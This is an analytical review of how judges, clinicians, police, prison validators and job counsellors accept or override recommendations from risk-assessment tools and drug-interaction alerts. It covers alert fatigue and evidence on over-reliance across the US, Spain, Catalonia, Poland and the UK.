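Judges override release recommendations most often where a mistake would be most visible. Voters and reporters can see the error when a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have done nothing wrong. Stevenson and Doleac argue that this gives judges a reason to be too strict, particularly where they must win re-election, as many in Kentucky must. Many of the Virginia judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed described the same imbalance. In New York, the rate at which judges follow release recommendations falls from 83% for misdemeanours to 11% for firearm and weapons charges, which fits this explanation well.

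A simpler possible explanation is that judges overestimate how much the current charge reveals about risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges tended to treat low-risk people as high-risk when the charge was serious, and to release high-risk people when it was minor. Fear of blame could explain the first error more easily than the second.

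A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders that could raise the upper end of the recommended sentence but not lower it, yet average sentences fell afterward. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesize that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. Incentives also seem to have mattered in New Jersey, where judges owe their jobs to governors who supported a bail reform that included risk assessment. The state's jail population fell steeply after the reform, but the reform changed much else at the same time, so the fall is weak evidence of how closely judges followed the scores.

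Blame cannot be the whole explanation, because judges sometimes override in the lenient direction. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,486 people in a large county in the south-eastern United States in 2017 and 2018. Pretrial staff, who had the PSA scores, recommended detaining 78% of them, but judges released 61%. The two agreed in only 53% of cases, and in nine out of ten disagreements the judge released someone whom staff wanted to detain. The matrix that accompanies the PSA contains no recommendation to detain, so these judges were mostly overriding advice that staff had added themselves.

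The same article summarises a 2022 study by Copp and colleagues of a different tool, used in a large south-eastern court district. Judges there also followed the tool's recommendation less than half the time, but when they overrode it, they usually set harsher terms.

Much of the variation in these rates comes from how far the recommendations depart from what judges normally do. New York's tool recommended release for 88% of people, but judges released only 63%. Judges therefore overrode at least 28% of the recommendations to release, even if everyone they released had been recommended for it. Officials can get a high acceptance rate by setting the threshold to match current practice, but the tool will then change few decisions.

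Judges' accounts suggest more reliance on risk assessments than the records do. Bechtel and colleagues cite a survey of courts in 30 places that use the PSA, where 80% of judges said it "always" or "often" informs their decisions. Those judges could still override it often, because a judge can read a score and then decide against it. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they invoked the scores selectively, under pressure from caseloads, the law and politics.

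### Do judges defer more over time?

The court records show no sign that judges gradually came to approve whatever the software recommended, which is a common worry about decision-support tools. More than half of Kentucky's increase in release without bail had disappeared within five years, and Virginia's judges appeared to use their risk score less over time. In New York, judges followed 54% of recommendations to release in nonviolent felony cases in 2021 and 50% in 2023.

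It is less clear that judges lost faith in the tools. New York's decline was small and came mainly from Queens, where the share of release recommendations that judges followed in violent felony cases fell from 38% to 27%. On Staten Island it rose from 26% to 35%. A larger drop came earlier, during 2020, when the citywide rate in these cases fell from 44% early in the year, before the pandemic, to 33% in the last quarter. A drop that sudden doesn't look like a gradual loss of faith, and the pandemic and a new bail law were both disrupting the courts at the time. By 2023, judges were also setting bail slightly less often in these cases than in 2021, so supervised release had replaced some bail as well as some unsupervised release.

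Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review concludes that risk assessment has had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, with frequent overrides and no evidence of over-reliance. "Modest effects" seems right for the courts described here. A 2019 pooled analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which the review cites, is more favourable to the tools. Across 22 observational studies, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool. If half of a group would otherwise have been incarcerated, that would lower the share to about 39%, which is not a trivial change. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak.

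The claim about over-reliance is harder to establish from these records. A judge who rejects most recommendations may still accept some bad ones without checking them, and this would not show up in an overall override rate. The review's evidence that influence declines over time also comes only from Virginia, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi themselves call for more studies that follow judges over several years.

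Nearly all of the research they reviewed comes from the United States, and they selected it through targeted searches instead of a systematic review. Most of the tools are simple points systems that use a few facts about a person's age and record. They found only one machine-learning tool in use, which Pennsylvania's parole board consulted. None of these tools could read a case file or write an argument for its recommendation, so judges' readiness to override a score from 1 to 6 may be a poor guide to how they would treat a tool that could.

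## How often do clinicians override alerts, and what is alert fatigue?

Clinicians override roughly eight or nine in ten of the drug-interaction alerts they see. Few judges reject recommendations that often, though the two rates aren't directly comparable. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, the idea that clinicians tire of alerts, but researchers have seldom tested it. Many of the alerts were probably never worth much attention.

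### Override rates for drug alerts

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 articles and found a rate of 90% (interval 85% to 95%).

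These averages cover hospitals with very different override rates, from 55.4% to 95.7% in the individual studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed. The 2024 review had an I² of 100%, an estimate that practically all of the variation between its studies reflects real differences instead of chance. The interval of 85% to 95% is a range for the average, so a hospital that installs the software could easily have a rate outside it. The two averages probably differ mainly because the reviewers included different studies.

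In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of several kinds of drug alert and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Rates also varied widely within one of those studies, by Ahn and colleagues, in which clinicians overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on the general wards.

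Override rates in some recent hospital records are at the upper end of the range. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. Pharmacists saw more of these alerts than any other group. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts that the software classed as "very severe" between 2019 and 2021.

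Despite these rates, interaction alerts seem to change some prescriptions. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients and found that alerts roughly doubled the odds of a change in prescribing. If clinicians would have changed 10% of risky orders without an alert, an increase of that size would raise the share to about 19%. The estimate is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.01, which is practically no effect, to 4.27. The review found no significant fall in the harmful interactions the alerts were meant to prevent.

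Alerts based on a patient's laboratory results seem to work better than drug interaction alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 studies, reports that laboratory-based alerts improved prescribing in 9 of the 11 studies that tested them separately, compared with 5 of 10 for interaction alerts. Most of the studies were weak. For example, only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies accounted for seasonal changes.

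### Tools that clinicians don't use

Interruptive alerts appear automatically, but clinicians have to open many other decision-support tools themselves, and often don't. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) found an average uptake of 34.2% (confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%), where uptake is the share of opportunities in which clinicians used or opened a tool.

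Uptake includes doctors who open a tool, read its advice and reject it, so the remaining 66% is not an override rate. Some studies count alerts, some count patients, and some count a clinician as a user after a single use. Results varied about as much as override rates did, with an I² of 99.9%.

The 34% comes from a small sample and may overstate typical uptake. Only 55 of the 443 trials that otherwise qualified for the review reported uptake. In 48 of those 55, the tool's developers also wrote the study, and they had reason to encourage clinicians to use it. Reporting has hardly improved since new guidelines on how to report trials of digital health tools were published in 2011. About 12% of eligible trials published up to that year reported uptake, compared with 13% of later trials.

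This gap makes disappointing trials hard to interpret. If a tool fails to improve care, its advice may have been bad, clinicians may have rejected good advice, or they may never have seen it. Kouri and colleagues found higher uptake where developers had checked that the patient data behind the advice were available and accurate, and where they had addressed other obstacles to following it, such as drug costs.

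### What does alert fatigue mean?

*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* traces the term "alert fatigue" to "alarm fatigue", which researchers observed in aviation and nuclear power, where false alarms were common. In medicine, alert fatigue usually means that clinicians dismiss alerts regardless of whether they matter, because they get too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. A high override rate doesn't establish that clinicians are dismissing alerts indiscriminately, or that the number or irrelevance of the alerts is the cause.

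In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found only one that gave an explicit criterion for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue, which assumes that more alerts mean more fatigue, the link that needs testing. The others mostly reported how many alerts appeared and how often clinicians accepted or overrode them. Only three of the 22 reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

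Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. To do this, a hospital would have to record responses when an alert was new, have experts judge which were right for the patient, and check whether the share of right responses later fell and stayed down. A one-month drop during a winter flu wave would not count as alert fatigue, because it would be brief and the flu wave could explain it.

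Under this definition, a doctor who correctly overrides 90% of alerts in the first month and 90% two years later does not have alert fatigue. If the hospital then adds many useless alerts and the doctor correctly ignores those too, the override rate rises but there is still no fatigue. Ray and colleagues present the definition as a hypothesis that needs testing. It is hard to apply in practice because most hospitals have used alerts for years and have no record of the early period. New doctors may also bring habits from their last hospital, so even a new alert may reach doctors who are already used to alerts.

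The behaviour people call alert fatigue could have at least three causes: clinicians may get too many alerts at once, see the same alert too often, or learn that the alerts are usually wrong. These causes call for different remedies, and a hospital can easily have all three.

### Too many alerts, or the same one again

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate overload from desensitisation, a declining response to an alert as it becomes familiar. They used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year, such as prompts that a patient was due for a vaccine, and about 1,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the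 reminders and practically none of the drug warnings.

For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder, so an acceptance rate of 20% would drop to 14%. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Each 5-percentage-point increase in that share went with a 10% relative fall in acceptance, for example from 20% to 18%. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference to acceptance.

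The study compared clinicians with one another and did not add or remove any reminders, so the 30% may not be the effect of adding one more reminder to a system. Low acceptance could also lead to more reminders, because a reminder that a clinician ignores will presumably come back at the next visit, while one that leads to a vaccination may not. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then see more of them, and more repeats, even if the number of reminders had no effect on their attention.

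One result is evidence against the overload theory. Clinicians who got more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders, and each additional warning was associated with nearly twice the likelihood of acceptance. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor explains this, such as having patients who take many drugs. Unmeasured factors may also explain the results that fit the theory.

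Clinicians' responses to repeated alerts look more like consistency than exhaustion. If they had overridden a drug warning for a patient, they overrode later repeats of it 99.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% if they had accepted the first warning.

Ancker and colleagues found no clear sign of desensitisation, though they had only six new reminders to test. Acceptance started high and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for people over 65, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But in an earlier experiment they cite, Embi and Leonard used alerts to prompt doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial, and the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

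*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians accepted 60% of these warnings in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024, with no significant change over the five years.

At an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai, the acceptance rate for alerts rose when the number of alerts rose. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks each prescription before the hospital issues it. In April 2024, pharmacists corrected the software's dosage rule for children using a common nasal spray. The number of flagged prescriptions for the spray rose from between 2 and 4 a month to 3,022 in May. The share of all flagged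 prescriptions that the hospital did not issue rose from 22% in March to 40% in May.

Doctors evidently found the new alerts easy to accept, since 85% of flagged spray prescriptions over the whole year did not go ahead. Without the spray prescriptions, the share of flagged prescriptions that did not go ahead would have been about 24% instead of 33%. By December the monthly share had fallen back to 33%. Doctors may have tired of the alerts, or they may have learned the correct dose and stopped triggering the alerts they used to accept, which would lower the acceptance rate even though the alerts had worked.

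### Alerts that are usually wrong

Even quite accurate software produces mostly false alarms when the danger it checks for is rare. Suppose doctors write 10,000 prescriptions, of which 1% are dangerous. The software flags 90% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and gives no alert for 90% of the safe ones (its specificity).

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
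| No alert | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value is 8.3%. In general, with prevalence standing for the share of prescriptions that are dangerous:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A doctor who judged every one of these alerts correctly would override 91.7% of them and stop all 90 dangerous prescriptions. A doctor who closed every alert without reading it would override 100%, only about 8 points more, and stop none of them. A doctor who dismissed 91.7% of the alerts at random would have the same override rate as the first doctor but would stop only 7 or 8 of the dangerous prescriptions.

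So it is reasonable to dismiss most of these alerts, but that doesn't make it reasonable to ignore them without checking. On average, one in twelve identifies a real danger. If each alert takes ten seconds to check, the doctor spends two minutes for every dangerous prescription found, which is worthwhile if the interaction could kill someone but a nuisance if it causes mild nausea. A hospital clinician quoted in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* makes a similar distinction: "For things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable."

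If the software caught all 100 dangerous prescriptions, its positive predictive value would rise only to 9.2%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would increase it to 48%, because false alarms would fall from 990 to 99. The original software would reach 50% if it were used only for patients among whom 10% of prescriptions are dangerous.

Real alerts can be about as unhelpful as the ones in this example. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The rest were irrelevant or concerned real risks that the doctor was already handling.

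At the teaching hospital with the "very severe" alerts, pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. Nearly half of all the alerts were for combining an oral anticoagulant with an injected one. The software searched for drug interactions over too long a period and ignored relevant facts about the patient, such as measurements of heart rhythm. These flaws make it less alarming that doctors overrode nearly nine in ten of the "very severe" alerts.

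Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may respond to alerts about as often as the alerts prove useful. Studies of alarms in other settings have found that people respond less when false alarms are common. If clinicians do this without reading each alert, they are in effect dismissing alerts at random. Their low response rate would then match how rarely the alerts are useful, but most of the dangerous prescriptions would still get through.

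### What changes the override rate?

Hospitals have tried ranking alerts by severity, making them harder to bypass, displaying them less intrusively and switching some off. Making them harder to bypass has by far the largest effect.

The best-known figures on ranking alerts by severity come from Paterno and colleagues, who compared two hospitals using data from 2004. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, they found that clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe interaction alerts at the hospital that ranked them, but only 34% at the one that did not. A 100% acceptance rate suggests that clinicians may have been unable to override those alerts. If so, the ranking itself explains little of the difference. The 88.2% override rate for "very severe" alerts shows that a severity label doesn't guarantee attention.

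From August 2006 to February 2007, the University of Pennsylvania ran a randomised trial of a more forceful alert for orders combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The alert blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes it as a "nearly hard stop". The trial assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this alert or to the hospitals' usual procedure, which involved a pharmacist.

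Clinicians whose orders were blocked dropped the order after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the other group. The trial counted an order as dropped if the clinician did not place it again within ten minutes, so clinicians may have placed some of these orders later.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the group with the block had waited too long for a drug they needed. Two of the delays involved warfarin and two the antibiotic. None of the patients came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. Clinicians in that group had given up 111 orders, about 28 for each delay. Brian Strom, who led the study, recalled that the board had at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from some patients would be unethical.

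The Shanghai hospital uses several degrees of force at once. Tang and colleagues give the results for all flagged prescriptions in 2024:

| Alert level | What the doctor must do | Flagged prescriptions | Not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise it or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise it | 3,427 | 96.9% |

These differences are very large, but the hospital did not assign the levels at random, and the problems at each level may differ. Doctors withdrew or changed 68% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. A wrong dose may be a slip the doctor is glad to correct, while the choice of drug is usually deliberate. The 96.9% is also weak evidence of whether doctors agreed with the mandatory alerts, because the software was designed to leave them no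 alternative.

There is little evidence for passive alerts, which are appealing because they don't interrupt clinicians. The 2025 review of 69 studies included before-and-after studies of both kinds of alert, and better prescribing was reported in all four studies of passive alerts and 38 of the 43 studies of interruptive ones. None of the randomised trials in the review tested a passive alert. The Shanghai reminders, which doctors could ignore, stopped only 1% of flagged prescriptions.

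Better timing may matter more than making the alert less conspicuous. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician complains about alerts that appear when someone opens a patient's chart: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". The reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study usually appeared at that moment too, which may be one reason clinicians ignored four in five of them.

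Removing alerts fairly directly tests whether their number is the problem. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) studied a hospital in Baltimore that switched off all but its severe interaction alerts in January 2014. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% in the five months before the change to 16.0% in the five months after. If the volume had been the problem, clinicians should have paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

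There was little sign of this. Among orders that triggered a single alert, acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9% for interaction alerts, stayed at 7.7% for duplicate-drug alerts, and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy alerts.

Even the rise for interaction alerts may not reflect a change in behaviour. Clinicians accepted 398 of 19,217 single interaction alerts before the switch and 175 of 4,461 afterwards. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have produced almost exactly the same increase. The same doubt applies to an earlier study, cited by Ancker and colleagues, in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a children's hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Removing useless alerts still saves time, which may be reason enough to do it.

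### Is "fatigue" the right word?

The term "alert fatigue" implies that clinicians once paid attention to alerts and then tired of them. For many drug alerts, nobody has shown that clinicians ever paid attention. In Ancker and colleagues' study, the median clinician accepted almost no drug warnings in any year from 2010 to 2013. The health centres had used the software since 2003, so acceptance could have fallen before the data began, but it is just as possible that clinicians judged the warnings useless from the start and never changed their minds.

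Some clinicians also reject the term "alert fatigue". One interviewee in the hospital study said that staff did not get effective alerts and did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved there". *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, 2025) describes disregarding relevant or urgent alerts as "chronic negligence". Yet the family doctors in the nine studies it reviewed complained about inaccurate alerts that did not reflect the patient's circumstances. A doctor who ignores an urgent warning may well be negligent, but the software's designers share the blame if they buried it among dozens of pointless ones.

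The painkiller warnings suggest that clinicians still respond when an alert contains new information, in this case a genetic test result that is easy to overlook and hard to guess. Clinicians accepted about 96% of the warnings for patients with no previous prescription for this type of painkiller, but 40% for patients who had taken one before, perhaps because those patients seemed to have tolerated it. The rates would not have differed so much if clinicians had stopped reading the alerts.

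Ray and colleagues propose a similar test. If clinicians dismissed alerts indiscriminately, they would override every type at a similar rate. Nanji and colleagues, whose study is included in Poly and colleagues' review, found that clinicians in outpatient practices overrode 29% of duplicate-drug alerts, 60% of interaction alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. The clinicians were clearly making some distinctions, though not necessarily good ones, since reviewers considered most overrides of interaction and kidney alerts inappropriate.

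The test is useful but far from conclusive. Tired clinicians could still learn to recognise and skip particular types of alert, which would make override rates differ between types. Equally high rates for every type could also mean that all the alerts were equally bad.

There is some evidence that bad alerts make clinicians miss good ones, which is the main worry behind the term "alert fatigue". Ancker and colleagues describe a 2011 study of warfarin interactions in which expert reviewers read patients' charts to identify inappropriate overrides. The only factor associated with those overrides was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. This is closer to distraction than to fatigue, since it involves alerts shown together and doesn't require attention to decline over time.

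A hospital whose clinicians have alert fatigue should show fewer alerts at once. If clinicians instead misunderstand a particular warning, Ray and colleagues argue that the hospital should make the warning's severity clearer. A hospital that mistakes this misunderstanding for fatigue could narrow the conditions that trigger the warning, which might then fail to appear for a patient who needed it.

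## Why do some public agencies accept nearly every result?

In about 95% of cases, Spanish police kept the risk level their domestic violence software calculated. Polish job centres changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the categories a computer assigned to unemployed people. Working conditions explain part of this, particularly in Poland, where agreeing with the software took much less effort than disagreeing. Staff also entered most of the answers the software used, so they could sometimes get the result they wanted without overriding anything.

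### Spain's domestic violence system

When a woman in Spain reports a violent partner, a police officer marks risk factors, such as whether the man used a weapon, as present or absent. The software, VioGén, weights the answers, adds them up and assigns a risk level. The officer then decides on protection measures associated with that level, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). Police check on the woman occasionally at the lowest levels and may guard her house or track the man's movements at the highest.

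Spanish police accept the risk level assigned by the VioGén software about 95% of the time, officials said in The New York Times' 2024 investigation, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. The figure seems to be ten years older than the article. AlgorithmWatch and *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), Eticas' outside audit of the system, both trace it to a 2014 study.

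Spain has changed the system substantially since then, so the current acceptance rate could be quite different from 95%. In March 2019, Spain added a separate calculation of homicide risk, and the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. A new version, VioGén-2, followed in October 2024, and the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) announced new police rules for it, effective 1 July 2025. According to the trade union CCOO, those rules abolish the lowest of the five risk levels, "not appreciated".

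AlgorithmWatch and Eticas both say officers could raise the risk level. If they could only raise it, an officer who thought it too high could not record that. In at least one case, though, officers lowered it. A Spanish court ruled against the Interior Ministry in September 2020 because the Civil Guard had failed to protect a woman properly. The software had rated her risk as low, and officers lowered this to "not appreciated", the lowest rating, without further enquiries, according to del Pozo Pérez (2023). The New York Times describes what appears to be the same case, the killing of Stefany González Escarraman by her husband in 2016, but attributes the lowest rating to the software. If the cases are the same, a human override contributed to one of VioGén's best-known failures.

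The newspaper also examined Spanish judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. Of these women, 55 had a rating of negligible or low risk.

In 2024, 83% of all active cases in the system were in the groups facing little risk. If the same share applied in the years of the killings, women with higher ratings were roughly four times as likely to be killed as the others, even though police gave them more protection. The software therefore probably detected real differences in danger, while still missing many women who needed help. The Interior Ministry objects that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. The ratings also don't show whether the officers in these 55 cases doubted the risk level.

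### Catalonia's prisons

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks, including whether a prisoner will reoffend. It affected about 7,713 people as of 2022, according to an audit cited by Euronews (2024). Staff normally interview each prisoner every six months and enter the answers. The software then rates the risk as low, medium or high, and about a hundred senior users, known as validators, decide whether that level is right.

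Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said the risk level assigned by the software matched the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more", as quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. His estimate, given in an interview, is much weaker evidence than a published count. It also measures only agreement on the risk level, not how often prisons acted on that level when they decided on parole or temporary leave. Camps stressed that a low rating doesn't guarantee release and a high one doesn't rule it out.

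The validators' agreement is striking because the tool's warnings were usually wrong. AlgorithmWatch reports an analysis of 2014 data in which only 18% of RisCanvi's predictions of reoffending came true. That positive predictive value is not far above that of some drug alerts that doctors routinely dismiss. One likely reason for the different responses is that a doctor can often see at once that an alert is irrelevant to the patient, whereas a validator won't find out for years, if ever, that a prisoner did not reoffend. A prisoner who probably won't reoffend can also reasonably be called "high risk" if their risk is well above average.

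There is no field record of how validators would rate prisoners without the tool, but an experiment has tested how a similar tool changes people's predictions. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison, then let them revise their answers after seeing the prediction of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. The participants, including professionals who use the real tool, moved towards the software's prediction and became slightly more accurate. The tool's influence therefore probably explains some of the agreement in Catalan prisons, though the answers in the experiment had no consequences for real prisoners.

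### Job centres in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". The software already held the answers to 8 of the 24 questions, such as the person's age and education. A counsellor covered the other 16 in an interview and ticked the answers, and the software calculated a profile. About a third of people were assigned to the third profile, which shut them out of most training and employment schemes, and they had no right of appeal.

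Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The figure comes from a 2015 ministry letter, so it covers only the system's early period.

Almost half of counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once. This is consistent with the 0.58% rate of changes, because in 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. If each person had one assessment, that rate comes to between one and two changes per counsellor. The counsellors who had changed a profile knew how to override the software and had been willing to do it, but they did it very rarely.

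### Why it was easier to agree

Polish counsellors had little time to form their own opinion. The average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day.

In those few minutes, the counsellor learned little about the person beyond what the form asked. The ministry also advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answer options, because it worried that people would lie to get a better profile. As a result, unemployed people couldn't point out when a counsellor had ticked the wrong box. There was also no outside fact to check the result against, because "employment potential" meant whatever the formula measured.

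Counsellors who agreed with the profile had nothing more to do once it appeared, but those who disagreed had to type a justification. The software displayed a warning that it logged every change, and the ministry could inspect the log. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska consider this one reason for the low override rate. Their later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), describes counsellors as reluctant to override the software even though they were critical of it. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, argues that research on over-reliance has focused on people's cognitive limitations and neglected the policies and organisations they work under.

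Lack of time for each interview is a less convincing explanation in Spain, where the first police assessment takes at least a couple of hours, according to AlgorithmWatch. But Spanish officers have heavy caseloads, and a police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Raising a woman's risk level commits the police to more patrols and monitoring, so an overstretched officer may have a reason to leave it unchanged.

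Britain's Home Office, which runs the immigration system, also has a tool that makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases recommends which enforcement step staff should consider next for a person who may be liable to removal from the country. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint from a campaign group, describes the process using the department's training manuals. Caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. After a rejection, they must also update other records so that the tool doesn't recommend the same thing again. In the part of the tool that prepares removals, caseworkers have 20 days to reverse a rejection but only 5 to reverse an acceptance. Managers can also generate reports on everything staff have done in the tool.

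Privacy International calls such features "design nudges" towards acceptance. The Home Office's reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a freedom of information ruling by Britain's data protection regulator. The department said it encouraged staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and set no targets for acceptance or rejection. It added that accepting a recommendation did not itself trigger the action, because staff still had to enter it in another system. The regulator accepted this account, but it was deciding whether the department had to release documents, and did not test how carefully caseworkers reviewed recommendations.

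The manuals also give a sensible purpose for asking staff to explain only their rejections, which is to find faults in the tool's rules or data. A department could get the same information with less pressure on staff to accept results if it also asked for reasons in a random sample of acceptances. Neither document gives an acceptance rate, so the Home Office example doesn't show how much the extra effort of rejecting a result affects staff decisions.

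Pretrial officers in Virginia, who prepare reports for judges, must write a justification for the court whenever they formally override the state's pretrial risk tool, and state guidelines tell them to override it in no more than 15% of cases (Riley 2024, *Overriding (In)justice*). A low override rate there would partly reflect compliance with that limit.

| | To accept | To disagree |
|---|---|---|
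| Polish job centres | Nothing more | Type a justification, which the ministry can inspect |
| Virginia pretrial officers | Nothing more | Write a justification for the court, in no more than 15% of cases |
| UK Home Office | Click "accept", then enter the action in another system | Give a reason, then update other records |

The extra effort of disagreeing can't be the whole explanation. Doctors at some hospitals and judges in Kentucky also had to give a reason only when they disagreed with the tool, yet they usually overrode it. But a judge needed to say only a couple of words over the phone, while a Polish counsellor had to write a reason that a ministry might read. And unlike a doctor who gets a drug alert, the counsellor had no earlier decision to defend.

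### Does a low override rate mean rubber-stamping?

In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas infers from the 95% figure that Spain is leaving the decision to an algorithm. That may be true, but the figure alone doesn't establish it.

Many of the cases may have been easy. Suppose that in four out of five cases, any experienced officer would choose the same level as the software. Officers who question the software and override it in a quarter of the remaining cases will still keep its level 95% of the time. To distinguish them from officers who never question it, we would need to know how often officers would choose the same level without seeing the software's. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted by The New York Times, suggests that people should state their decision before they see the software's. She wants to protect human judgment, but the practice would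 also provide this baseline.

Officers also exercise judgment before the software produces a result. They have to turn the account of someone who may be frightened or in shock into ticks on a questionnaire. Over 80% of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire, which is a serious weakness in the system. Because officers fill it in, the risk level partly reflects their own reading of the case, so some agreement between officer and software is built in.

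Some officials go further and adjust the answers to see whether the recommendation changes. One Virginia pretrial officer told Riley that when a defendant is on the border between a recommendation for and against release, "I will go back and play with it and change it". The officer was referring to the questions on employment and history of drug abuse, which are vague enough to allow this. Two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a defendant had to work 20 or 30 hours a week to count as employed. The officer said that changing the answers usually didn't change the recommendation, but in a few cases it did. A log would record the officer as having accepted the recommendation in those cases.

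Polish counsellors had similar discretion. The form's list of obstacles to finding work left out homelessness, so a counsellor might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Counsellors also had to decide whether someone who would move abroad only for a good salary counted as willing to move abroad. One strategy they described was making sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the software calculated. That placement cut the person off from help, so hidden discretion isn't necessarily kinder than following the software.

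These interviews show that staff adjust answers, but not how often, so we can't assume that Polish counsellors secretly corrected a large share of the results. They had little time to do so, and many may have just wanted to get through the queue.

The evidence of rubber-stamping is strongest in Poland, mainly because the interviews lasted only four minutes. The 0.58% override rate alone doesn't show it, since counsellors could have thought carefully about each person and agreed with the software. In Spain, police had more time and the figure is old, so it is much less clear how closely they reviewed the results. For Catalonia, the only evidence is an official's estimate.

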